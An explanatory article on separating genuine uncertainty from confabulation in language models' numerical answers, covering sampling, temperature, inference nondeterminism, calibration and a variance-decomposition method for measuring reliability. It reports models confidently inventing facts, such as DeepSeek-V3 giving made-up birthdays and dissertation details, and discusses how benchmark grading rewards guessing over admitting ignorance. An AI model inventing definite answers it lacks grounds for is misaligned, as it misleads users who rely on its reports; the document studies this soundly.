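# Distinguishing Genuine Uncertainty from Confabulation in Language Model Estimates

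## Why a language model gives different numbers to the same question

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, one short piece at a time. When asked for a quantity, such as a town's population or the year of an event, it answers with a number, and it often gives a different number when asked again. The *spread* is the variation among a model's answers to one question, over repeated runs or new phrasings. Part of the answers or of their spread may be *signal*, meaning that it would change if the true quantity, or the model's knowledge of it, were different. The rest comes from wording, chance and invention, and a reader can't separate it from signal by looking at the numbers alone.

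Suppose someone asks a model for the population of a small town in ten separate conversations, telling it to reply with only the number, and gets 4200, 3800, 4200, 4500, 4200, 5100, 3800, 42000, 4200 and 4600. These answers are invented, but real answers vary just as much. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. In ten separate trials, the same model answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one.

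### How a model writes a number

Language models process text as *tokens*, chunks that are often three or four characters long. Some models have a single token for a common number, while others, such as Meta's older Llama 2, use one token per digit (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026, *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*). At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, and adds that token to the text. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer text.

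The probability of a whole number follows from these steps. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, writes it, for one way of spelling the number *n* in tokens *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, as

$$P(n) = \Big[\prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{prompt}, v_{<i})\Big] \times P(\text{stop} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

The probability that a model answers with a particular number is the product of each token's probability, given everything before it, and the probability that the model stops after the last token. The stopping probability is needed because any run that writes 4200 writes 42 first, and the answer is 42 only if the model stops there.

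In an invented example, a model that writes one digit per token gives a probability of 0.8 to an opening 4, 0.6 to a 2 after it, 0.95 to each of the two zeros, and 0.9 to stopping there. The product is about 0.39, so the model returns 4200 in roughly four runs in ten. In about four runs in a hundred, it writes the same four digits but doesn't stop, which makes the answer at least ten times larger. The stray 42000 in the list could have arisen that way. Piskorz and colleagues note that a number's size depends on where the decimal point goes and where the digits end, which the model often settles late in writing the number.

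Ten runs are also a small sample. If each run has a 0.39 probability of giving 4200, that answer will appear between two and six times in about nine out of ten batches of ten runs, even when nothing changes between batches.

The user can widen or narrow the spread with a setting called *temperature*. If *y*ᵢ is the model's raw score for token *i*, its probability at temperature *T* is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

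If a model is choosing between two digits whose scores differ by 1, it picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. The scores are the same in all three cases, so the width of a spread of answers means little without knowing the temperature. Temperature also rescales the scores at every token, so, as Ansari warns, one can't find a number's probability at a new temperature by rescaling the number's overall probability at the old one.

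### Why temperature zero does not settle it

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token every time. Ten runs should then give identical answers, but on most online services they don't.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at the 103rd, in giving his birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

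The cause is rounding. Computers store the values in a model's calculations with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its fastest routines change the order of additions depending on the batch size. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. Horace He repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same hardware and got exactly the same result each time, which is evidence against the common explanation that results vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

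Most of these differences are harmless. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), they affect the last digit of a score and change the answer only when two tokens are nearly tied. After one such change, though, the model generates the rest of its answer from a different text.

Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of draws, makes the draws repeatable but does not remove the rounding differences, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. The remedy is to keep the order of additions the same whatever the batch. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts using routines that do this. The routines were slower. In a separate test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better of two early versions. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt such routines.

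In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models, all old by now, ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero. Accuracy differed between runs by up to 15%. The chosen option varied much less than the text around it. On one navigation task, GPT-4o picked the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions, while the full text matched for only 46%. On college mathematics, it picked the same option every time for just half the questions. Runs disagreed more when outputs were longer, so a bare number, which has few tokens and few chances of a tie, should be among the steadier cases. Still, when Ansari computed the most probable integer for the same models on two machines with different hardware and number formats, the results under greedy decoding (the temperature-zero rule) matched in only 93.6% of 125 comparisons.

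### Wording, reasoning and the choice of model

The variation described so far occurs even when the wording of the question stays the same. A *rewording* is a new phrasing that keeps the question's meaning and correct answer and adds no hint. "How many people live there?" and "What is the town's population?" have the same answer, but the model is continuing a different text in each case, so its calculations can produce different probability distributions.

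*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) compared exact repeats of a prompt with slightly reworded versions. At temperature zero, the number of distinct outputs from GPT-4o-mini was 24% of the number of runs for exact repeats and 57% for reworded prompts. For a small Llama model, the figures were 9% and 27%. At temperature 0.7, nearly every output was new, whether or not the prompt was reworded. These results are weak evidence about numerical estimates, because Nicholson tested two small models, used mostly open-ended writing tasks, and counted any change in wording as a difference, even when the meaning stayed the same.

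Many current models also write out a *reasoning trace*, a stretch of working, before they give the answer. One trace for the town might start from the number of schools, another from the population of the county. The chance of a final number *n* is then an average over all the traces *r* that the model might write for the question *q*:

$$P(n \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(n \mid q, r)$$

By the end of a reasoning trace, the number may be almost fixed, with nearly all the spread between runs coming from differences in their traces. Setting the temperature to zero is also less of a safeguard here, because a long trace has many points where the top tokens are almost equally likely. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that small rounding differences in the early tokens of reasoning models can lead to different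 chains of thought and change the accuracy of the answers.

The answer also depends on the model. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT's reply dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon, DeepSeek's to 2005 at Harvard, and Llama's to 2007 at MIT. The dissertation is from 2001, and all three titles were also wrong. Someone who saw only one reply would not have known that the models disagreed.

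### Missing knowledge and open questions

Sampling shows a model's probability distribution but doesn't explain why it is wide. Statisticians distinguish two reasons. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Perhaps the model's training text mentioned the town twice but never gave its population. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from real variation in the quantity, and here the term also covers ambiguity in the question. The town may have had 4200 people at one census and 4500 at the next, and the count may or may not include the surrounding villages. Two of the ten answers could therefore be correct, each for a different reading of the question.

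In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty differ in what would narrow the answers. More information about the town reduces epistemic uncertainty. With the other kind, a more specific question ("at the 2021 census, within the town boundary") removes ambiguity, but nothing removes the variation in a quantity that changes from day to day, such as the time it takes to drive across town. Both kinds can produce the same ten numbers, so you can't always tell them apart from the answers alone.

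A language model that lacks the relevant knowledge may still give a number instead of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues trace this to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to imitate a large body of text, which includes some facts, such as people's birthdays, that it can't infer from any pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they predict that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

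*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, 70% are correct. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies the idea to a model's own probabilities, which are calibrated if they can be read as accurate confidences. On that reading, the 4200 that came up in four runs of ten has a confidence of about 40%. Checking whether that confidence is accurate requires collecting many questions whose most common answer has a similar share of runs and counting how many of those answers are right.

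A calibrated model can also be wrong most of the time. A model that knew nothing about birthdays and gave each date a probability of 1 in 365 would be perfectly calibrated, but the date it wrote would be wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and Vempala observe that the later training that reduces false statements tends to reduce calibration too.

### Two meanings of "confabulation"

The word "confabulation" comes from medicine, where it means a patient's filling of gaps in memory with false accounts, without intending to deceive. Language model researchers use it in two conflicting senses.

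Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", where arbitrary means that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The test, according to a blog post by OATML, their research group at Oxford, is to ask again with a different seed and see whether the answer changes. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training text contained them. It suits their method, semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning.

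Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define confabulation in nearly the opposite way in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They use the term for a wrong answer that the model gives under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try, without ever expressing doubt. If any variant produces the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", because they reason that the model had the knowledge. The sotorasib case would be a semantic illusion under this definition. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

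| Answers to the town question | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers that keep changing, never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Wrong at first, right in some other runs | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| One wrong number in every run and every wording | Another kind of error | Confabulation |

Neither sense fits numerical estimates well. The first leaves out invented answers that stay the same from run to run. Ansari's experiment asked for a random whole number from 1 to 30, so there was no fact to know. When its reply was already begun with "Answer:", the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-3-4B gave 17 a probability of 1.000. Ten runs would all return 17, and a test that looks for changing answers would not detect a problem.

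Under the second sense, a lucky guess can count as knowledge. A model that guesses blindly among ten equally likely values, one of them correct, has a 96% chance of hitting the right value at least once in 30 independent tries. Under the rule of Kim and colleagues, it would then wrongly count as knowing the answer. Guesses are often right by accident when the answer is a small number, but rarely when it is a name or title.

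From here on, *confabulation* means a definite answer given without information about the thing asked, whether the answer varies between runs or repeats exactly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a paper from April 2026, also starts from the idea of an answer without enough knowledge to support it, but ties the term to answers that contradict one another. The broader definition covers both the shifting birthdays and the fixed 17, and a confabulated number can even be correct by chance. However, no one can directly check whether an answer meets this definition because, as Kim and colleagues concede, no one can verify from the outside whether a model has a piece of knowledge. The case for calling a number confabulated therefore has to rest on how the answers behave under test.

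## What each explanation of the spread predicts

The claim that the ten population answers carry a signal could mean any of three things. The first is that larger towns get a higher median. The second is that the median is further from the truth when the answers scatter more. The third is that the answers scatter more when the quantity itself varies or when people disagree about it. Each of these can be true while the other two are false, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

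### Centre, error and variation in the world

Invented cases show how some of the claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a model's median answers rise with the true populations of towns, but its answers always scatter by about 10%, whether the median is 2% off or 40% off. You could rank the towns by size from its answers, but you couldn't tell which medians to trust.

Another model's answers centre on 4,000 for every town, so the centre can't be used to tell large towns from small ones. But the answers vary little for towns that do have about 4,000 people and widely for towns with 500 or 30,000, so a wide spread indicates a bad estimate.

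Suppose a model is asked how long people wait for a bus on two routes. On the first, the wait is almost always 7 to 9 minutes. On the second, it ranges from 2 to 22 minutes and averages 12. The model's answers centre on 20 minutes for both routes and vary more for the second. The spread of the answers follows the variation in real waits, but the model's error is larger on the first route, where its answers agree more closely.

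Of the three claims, the one linking width to the model's own error has been tested most directly. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question from models of many sizes, grouped the answers by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the samples with how often that group was right. For *base* models, which have had only the first stage of training, the two nearly always matched. Where 70% of the samples agreed, about 70% of the majority answers were correct.

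One explanation is that training tends to correct mismatches between a model's probabilities and its accuracy because the correction is simple. If a model gave its top answers a probability of 70% across a set of questions but got only 60% of them right, lowering that probability would improve its predictions of text. This argument requires the model to be able to predict, before it writes anything, which answers it is likely to give.

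The match often broke down after further training with rewards or human preferences, usually because the models became overconfident. It also broke down when base models wrote out their reasoning on school mathematics problems. In that case the most common answer was almost always right, but only a modest share of the samples gave it, so the spread was wide even though the centre was correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to follow requests. The extra training raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but worsened calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. Most people use only instruction-tuned models. Nakkiran and colleagues also marked each answer as right or wrong, so their result doesn't show that a wider numerical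 range goes with a larger numerical error.

The claim about variation in the world has less support. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer opinion-survey questions in the role of people with a given race, sex, age, education, income and party. People who share such a description disagree with one another, but the model gave the same answer in all 50 runs for 57% of the pairings of person and question.

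The model did have information about the disagreement. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match with the real survey results) to 1 (no overlap), the pooled answers of 100 simulated people scored 0.46. When Jang and colleagues instead asked the model once to describe how the public would answer, its description scored 0.22. A narrow spread over repeated runs is therefore poor evidence that the quantity is steady or that people agree about it.

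Ambiguous questions make the width of the spread even harder to interpret. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that measures of uncertainty predict errors best when missing knowledge is the only source of uncertainty. If a question has several valid answers, correct answers vary and so appear uncertain. If a question is unclear, models often settle on one reading and answer it with apparent confidence, so the measured uncertainty is too low. Ambiguity can also make the measured uncertainty too high. In an example from *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a predictor that relied on semantic entropy gave an ambiguous question a 73.8% chance of a wrong answer because the model's answers were diverse.

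### An equation for the answers

A simple equation separates the explanations. For question *q* in wording *w* on run *r*, write the answer as

$$y_{qwr} = a + b\,x_q + u_{qw} + e_{qwr}$$

Here *x* is the true value, and *a* is a constant added to every answer. The slope *b* is how much the answer changes when the true value rises by one. The wording effect *u* is the same whenever the wording is the same, while the sampling noise *e* changes from run to run and averages to zero. For quantities that range from hundreds to millions, *x* and *y* should be logarithms, so that the equation describes proportional differences.

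A perfectly informed model has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. A model that invents its answers entirely has *b* = 0, so its answers don't depend on the true value and consist of a constant, a wording effect and noise. An intermediate model with *a* = 2500 and *b* = 0.5 gives average answers of 3500 and 6500 for towns of 2000 and 8000 people. The order is right and the difference is half what it should be, so the answers contain some information about the true populations even though both are far off.

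The centre of the answers tracks the truth if *b* is above zero. The other two claims are about the size of *e*, and whether it grows with the model's error or with the variability of the quantity. The equation doesn't tie *b* to *e*, so invented answers can have any amount of scatter. Like Gemma-3-4B with its fixed 17, GPT-4o mostly repeated one number when Jang and colleagues asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of calls, and 37 in 52% of calls when they told it not to pick 42.

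One question is not enough to determine *b*. If a town has 4200 people and the answers average 4200, then *a* = 0 with *b* = 1 fits perfectly, but so does *a* = 4200 with *b* = 0. Telling them apart requires asking about several towns of different sizes.

The wording effect differs between models. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot, and found that paraphrasing the question consistently accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chatbot's answers. When a chatbot's answers change with the phrasing, the change may therefore be a side effect of this later training, and the underlying knowledge may be steadier than the answers suggest.

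Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, similarly split the variation in answers into shares for the question, the wording and a remainder. They point out that the remainder mixes sampling noise, missing knowledge and real openness in the task, so a large *e* alone doesn't show which of these produced it. They also note that consistent answers can be wrong. A model trained only on economic data from 2020 could give steady, coherent but outdated answers about 2023.

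Their warning points to a gap in the equation, which has no term for a mistake that is specific to one question and the same every time. Suppose a model has learned one wrong birthday for each name. Its answers differ between people but not between runs or wordings, so all the variation comes from the question, yet *b* is zero. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors repeated across samples remain as common, or become more common, as models get larger. Because these errors are stable across runs, only a comparison with true values can rule them out.

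### Knowing the kind but not the case

Most numerical answers are neither pure knowledge nor pure invention. A model may have *reference-class knowledge*, meaning that it knows what is typical of a kind of thing without knowing the particular case. It may have learned that market towns in a certain region have around 4000 people and have learned nothing about this one. To allow for that, split the true value into the average for its class, *c*, and the case's own difference from that average, *d*, and give each part its own slope:

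$$y_{qwr} = a + b_c\,c_q + b_d\,d_q + u_{qw} + e_{qwr}$$

If the model has only reference-class knowledge, *b*_c is near 1 and *b*_d is 0. Its answers change when you ask about a city instead of a village, but not when you ask about a different village.

A known order of magnitude with invented digits is a special case. Suppose a model always gets the number of digits right and fills in the digits at random. Take places with populations from 100 to ten million, spread evenly over the five orders of magnitude on a logarithmic scale. In base-10 logarithms, the variance of the known part is 2 and that of the invented part is 1/12, so the slope over the whole set is

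$$b = \frac{2}{2 + 1/12} \approx 0.96$$

A chart of these answers against the truth would look impressive, even though the slope is zero among towns with between 1000 and 9999 people. Any claim that a model's answers track the truth therefore needs to specify the range of cases, because a test on very different cases can hide a complete inability to tell similar ones apart.

Whether such an answer counts as confabulation depends on how precise it is. Someone who knows only what market towns are like could reasonably estimate "a few thousand", but would have no basis for "4217". Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a bluff about a date tends to be as specific as "September 30" where "Sometime in autumn" would be honest. The town prompt asked for a bare number, which ruled out an honest approximation such as "a few thousand". An invented town with the same description can serve as a control.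 If the model knows only what such towns are like, it should give much the same answers for both towns.

### The birthday example

DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday were invented, but their spread is a signal that the model didn't know the answer. The birthday is in autumn, and a model that knew only the season would have given autumn dates. None of the three was in autumn, so the answers show no trace of even coarse knowledge and are worthless as estimates of the birthday.

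Three different dates are quite strong evidence about the model. If it picked each date blindly from 365, three runs would give three different dates more than 99% of the time. If it gave the correct date in nine runs out of ten, all three would differ less than 3% of the time. Three different dates are therefore at least 35 times more likely if the model is guessing blindly than if it is usually right. Each date is invented, but the spread still correctly shows that the model can't reliably give the right one. Both can be true because the first is about the centre of the answers and the second is about their width.

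The inference doesn't run the other way, since an ignorant model can also repeat one invented date every time.

*Paper close reading*, a 2026 blog post, tried the same prompt on newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 replied that they did not know. DeepSeek's default chat model again invented a date three times in a row, and did the same with written reasoning switched on. When the prompt gave it the option of saying it did not know, it did so. These were only a few tries, but they suggest that the model could recognise its ignorance and that the prompt's wording determined whether it would admit it.

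### Why training and grading reward guessing

For the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on errors. They show that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any model can serve as a recogniser, if one calls a statement valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's error rate when it writes then satisfies

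$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{rec}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err_rec is its error rate as a recogniser, tested on an even mixture of valid and false statements. *V* is the set of valid statements, *E* is the set of plausible false ones, and *δ* measures miscalibration.

For birthdays, *E* is much larger than *V*, since each person has 364 false dates and one true one. No pattern separates the true date from the rest, so for people the training text never covered, recognition is close to chance and the bound approaches an error rate of 100%. A model can avoid these errors only if *δ* is large. For example, a model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would predict text poorly, and this stage trains it to predict text well.

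The grading that rewards guessing after this stage is common. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. They propose taking points off for wrong answers and saying so in the question. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points and a right one earns 1, a model that is right with probability *p* expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

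which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and guessing pays only above 90% confidence.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, tests the incentive on four models from 2025 with 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and gave no final answer if it judged the two inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. The other three models also gave fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, therefore fell for every model, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason to reject this method.

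The experiment also supports the link between width and error. Comparing just two answers caught about two thirds of Gemini's mistakes. In the rest, the two answers agreed.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that better incentives would be enough. They distinguish calibration from *discrimination*, the ability to separate one's right answers from one's wrong ones. A model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and published methods mostly score 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. In a simulation with a score of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding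 52% of the right answers. At 0.85, the loss was still about 28%.

If that is so, a model with perfect incentives would still have to choose between many errors and many unnecessary refusals. Yona and colleagues propose that the model answer and express its doubt. They define uncertainty by the spread, so a model is "uncertain" when it would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. This definition doesn't cover confident mistakes, which they expect only more knowledge to fix.

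The disagreement is over whether models already have the information that separates their right answers from their wrong ones. DeepSeek's change of behaviour on the birthday question suggests that they sometimes do. But when Kalai and colleagues stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for wrong answers in the question, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. That experiment changed only the prompt, so it remains open how much a model could learn from training under such penalties.

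*Paper close reading* raises a different objection: leading models now invent fewer facts even as their benchmark scores rise, which is odd if the benchmarks reward invention. This may partly be because developers can resist the incentive with only a small loss of accuracy. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than the older o4-mini because it abstained more, although its accuracy was slightly lower.

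### The predictions side by side

The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own, although several can hold at once, as in the birthday example. The column for fictional cases assumes that the model gives an answer, but models vary widely in how often they do. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up species names and allowed them to reply "NA". The share of invented answers ranged from 0.5% to 92% across models.

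| Explanation | Under rewording | When the true quantity changes | For a fictional case | Against real outcomes | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the case | Same centre | Answers follow, even among similar cases | Wider scatter than for real cases | Small errors | No link with the truth among similar cases |
| Reference-class knowledge only | Same centre | Answers follow between kinds, not within a kind | Same answers as for a real case of that kind | Right on average for the kind, wrong on individual cases | Answers rank similar cases correctly |
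| Invention that varies | New answers each time | No systematic change | Same scatter as for real cases | No link with the truth | Answers follow the truth over many cases |
| Invention that repeats | Same answer | Same answer, or another fixed wrong one | A fixed answer | No link with the truth | Answers follow the truth over many cases |
| Wording effect | Centre shifts, and shifts back with the old wording | Shifts between wordings remain | Shifts between wordings remain | Error depends on the wording | Averages over many runs agree between wordings |
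| Sampling noise | No shift beyond what exact repeats produce | Scatter remains around the new centre | Scatter remains | Averaging runs reduces the error | Averages over many runs differ between wordings |
| Variation in the world | Same width | Width grows for more variable quantities | Width follows the variability described | Width matches the spread of measured values | Same width for steady and variable quantities |

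## Measuring how much of the spread comes from wording, chance and the quantity itself

To find out where the spread in a model's answers comes from, a researcher can ask about a hundred towns, using every wording for every town and repeating each question several times. The researcher then compares how much the few thousand answers differ between towns, between wordings and between exact repeats. Ten answers about one town aren't enough to separate these sources. The mathematics comes from *generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963 to work out how much a test score depends on conditions such as who marks it.

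### Setting up the questions

The quantities should all be of one kind, such as the populations of 100 towns in one region. A set that ranges from hamlets to capitals would make almost any model look good, as it did for the model with invented digits, which got a slope of 0.96. Drawing the towns at random from an official list is also better than choosing them from memory, since the towns that come to mind are probably the ones training text mentions most.

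In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters, Kishore (2026) recommends six to ten wordings, because fewer give a very imprecise estimate of the variance between wordings. In Kishore's simulated data, which had four wordings, the estimate was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

Each combination of town and wording needs at least two runs, because a single run can't separate chance from a wording's effect on that particular town. With 100 towns, ten wordings and five runs of each combination, the total is 5,000 calls to the model. Every call should start a new conversation, and the order of calls should be random so that a change in the service halfway through doesn't affect only some of the towns. Jhang (2026) worked this way in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, a study of about 32,000 calls,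 and allowed one retry after an unreadable reply. Researchers can compare models by running the same grid on each.

Refusals need separate treatment. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found that Llama 3.1-8B refused two survey questions, on homosexuality and abortion, in all 30 wordings they tried. Counting the refusals as zero variation would have made the model's responses to those questions look perfectly reliable, so Nguyen and Ahmad excluded the refusals.

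As in the earlier equation, positive quantities belong on a logarithmic scale. On the ordinary scale, the errors for a few large towns would outweigh all the others. In base-10 logarithms, 4,200 becomes 3.62 and 42,000 becomes 4.62, and a difference of 0.1 means about 26%. Zero has no logarithm, so *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that models recommend, adds 0.5 to every count before taking logarithms.

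### Checking that the rewordings ask the same thing

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts an altered question if it has the same correct answer and keeps all the information needed to reach it. Three experts and a GPT-5 judge applied this rule to the riskiest alterations, such as typos and deleted words. The judge found only five failures in 2,400 cases, all from small changes in critical places. Splitting the words "greater than" could change the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" could make it unclear how two quantities were related. In a question about a town, deleting "within the boundary" would cause a similar problem. When experts rated paraphrases, Romanou and colleagues also made about 5% of them deliberately bad to see whether the raters would notice.

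A rewording must not add a hint either. "How many thousands of people live there?" has the same correct answer as "How many people live there?", but it suggests that the population is in the thousands.

Equivalent prompts can differ in many other ways. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists several, including the role they give the model ("You are an expert evaluator" or just "You evaluate") and the grammar of the instruction ("Compare" or "Your task is to compare").

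Kishore lets the format of the answer vary, while Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, keeps it fixed. The case for fixing it is stronger when the answer is a number, because a model that may write a paragraph first is doing a different task from one that must reply with only a figure. A change of format can also badly distort the results. In Messing's study, one of five wordings for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accidentally left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

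A language model can write the rewordings. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) used a prompt that told the model to vary only vocabulary and sentence structure. But Romanou and colleagues warn that a model's paraphrases may be easier for models to answer because they make the language more uniform, so it is sensible to add a few rewordings written by different people.

### Splitting the variance

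The *law of total variance* holds for any data in groups. The total variance equals the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within the groups. Write *Y* for an answer on the log scale and *Q* for the town it concerns:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_Q\big(E[Y \mid Q]\big) + E_Q\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid Q)\big]$$

Here *E* means an average. The last term mixes wording and chance, so the next step is to apply the law again inside each town, grouping its answers by wording *W*. Only the variation between exact repeats, *R*, is then left over:

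$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_Q\big(E[Y \mid Q]\big) + E_Q\big[\text{Var}_W(E[Y \mid Q,W])\big] + E_{Q,W}\big[\text{Var}_R(Y \mid Q,W)\big]$$

Romanou and colleagues derive the same three terms, which measure differences between questions, sensitivity to wording, and chance.

The wording term still covers two effects. A wording may raise the answers for all towns by the same proportion, which leaves their order alone, or it may raise some and lower others. Because every town appears in every wording, a *crossed random-effects model* can separate the two:

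$$y_{qwr} = \mu + \alpha_q + \beta_w + \gamma_{qw} + \varepsilon_{qwr}$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, *α* is the town's own effect, *β* is the wording's effect on all towns, *γ* is the extra effect of this wording on this town, and *ε* is the noise between runs. The wording effect *u* from the previous section's equation is now split into *β* + *γ*, and *α* now includes everything about a town's answers that stays the same across wordings and runs. The model treats these terms as independent, so their variances add up to the total variance.

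It would be a mistake to read the variance between towns directly off their average answers, because those averages still contain some noise. With ten wordings and five runs each, the expected variance of the town averages is

$$\sigma^2_\alpha + \frac{\sigma^2_\gamma}{10} + \frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{50}$$

and the last two terms have to come off. The exact repeats give the noise variance *σ*²_ε directly, and a similar subtraction gives *σ*²_γ. Statistical software does all this in one step. In the R package lme4, which Kishore and Messing both use, the command is

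```
lmer(log10_answer ~ 1 + (1|town) + (1|wording) + (1|town:wording))
```

The method also works when some answers are missing. Deleting 3% of Kishore's simulated ratings at random changed each variance by at most 0.001, though real refusals are rarely random.

The statistical model estimates one noise variance for all the towns. If the language model's estimates are well grounded for some towns and guesses for others, that variance averages small and large spreads, so it's worth comparing the repeats for each town before relying on it. A related method, the generalized linear mixed model, suits answers that are either right or wrong. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend it for AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.

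### From variances to reliability

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in the answers that comes from differences between the towns, and not from wording or chance. For answers averaged over *n*_w wordings and *n*_r runs of each, the reliability for ranking the towns is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_\alpha}{\sigma^2_\alpha + \dfrac{\sigma^2_\gamma}{n_w} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{n_w n_r}}$$

The variance *σ*²_β is absent because a wording that raises every answer equally can't change the ranking, provided that every town gets the same wordings. It does matter to someone who needs the actual populations, so the reliability for absolute levels includes it:

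$$\frac{\sigma^2_\alpha}{\sigma^2_\alpha + \dfrac{\sigma^2_\beta}{n_w} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_\gamma}{n_w} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{n_w n_r}}$$

In an invented example, the variances in log10 units are 0.30 between towns, 0.01 for wording, 0.06 for town × wording and 0.05 for repeats. The ranking reliability of a single answer is 0.30/0.41, or 0.73. Averaging over ten wordings, with five runs of each, cuts the last two variances to 0.006 and 0.001 and raises the reliability to 0.30/0.307, or 0.98.

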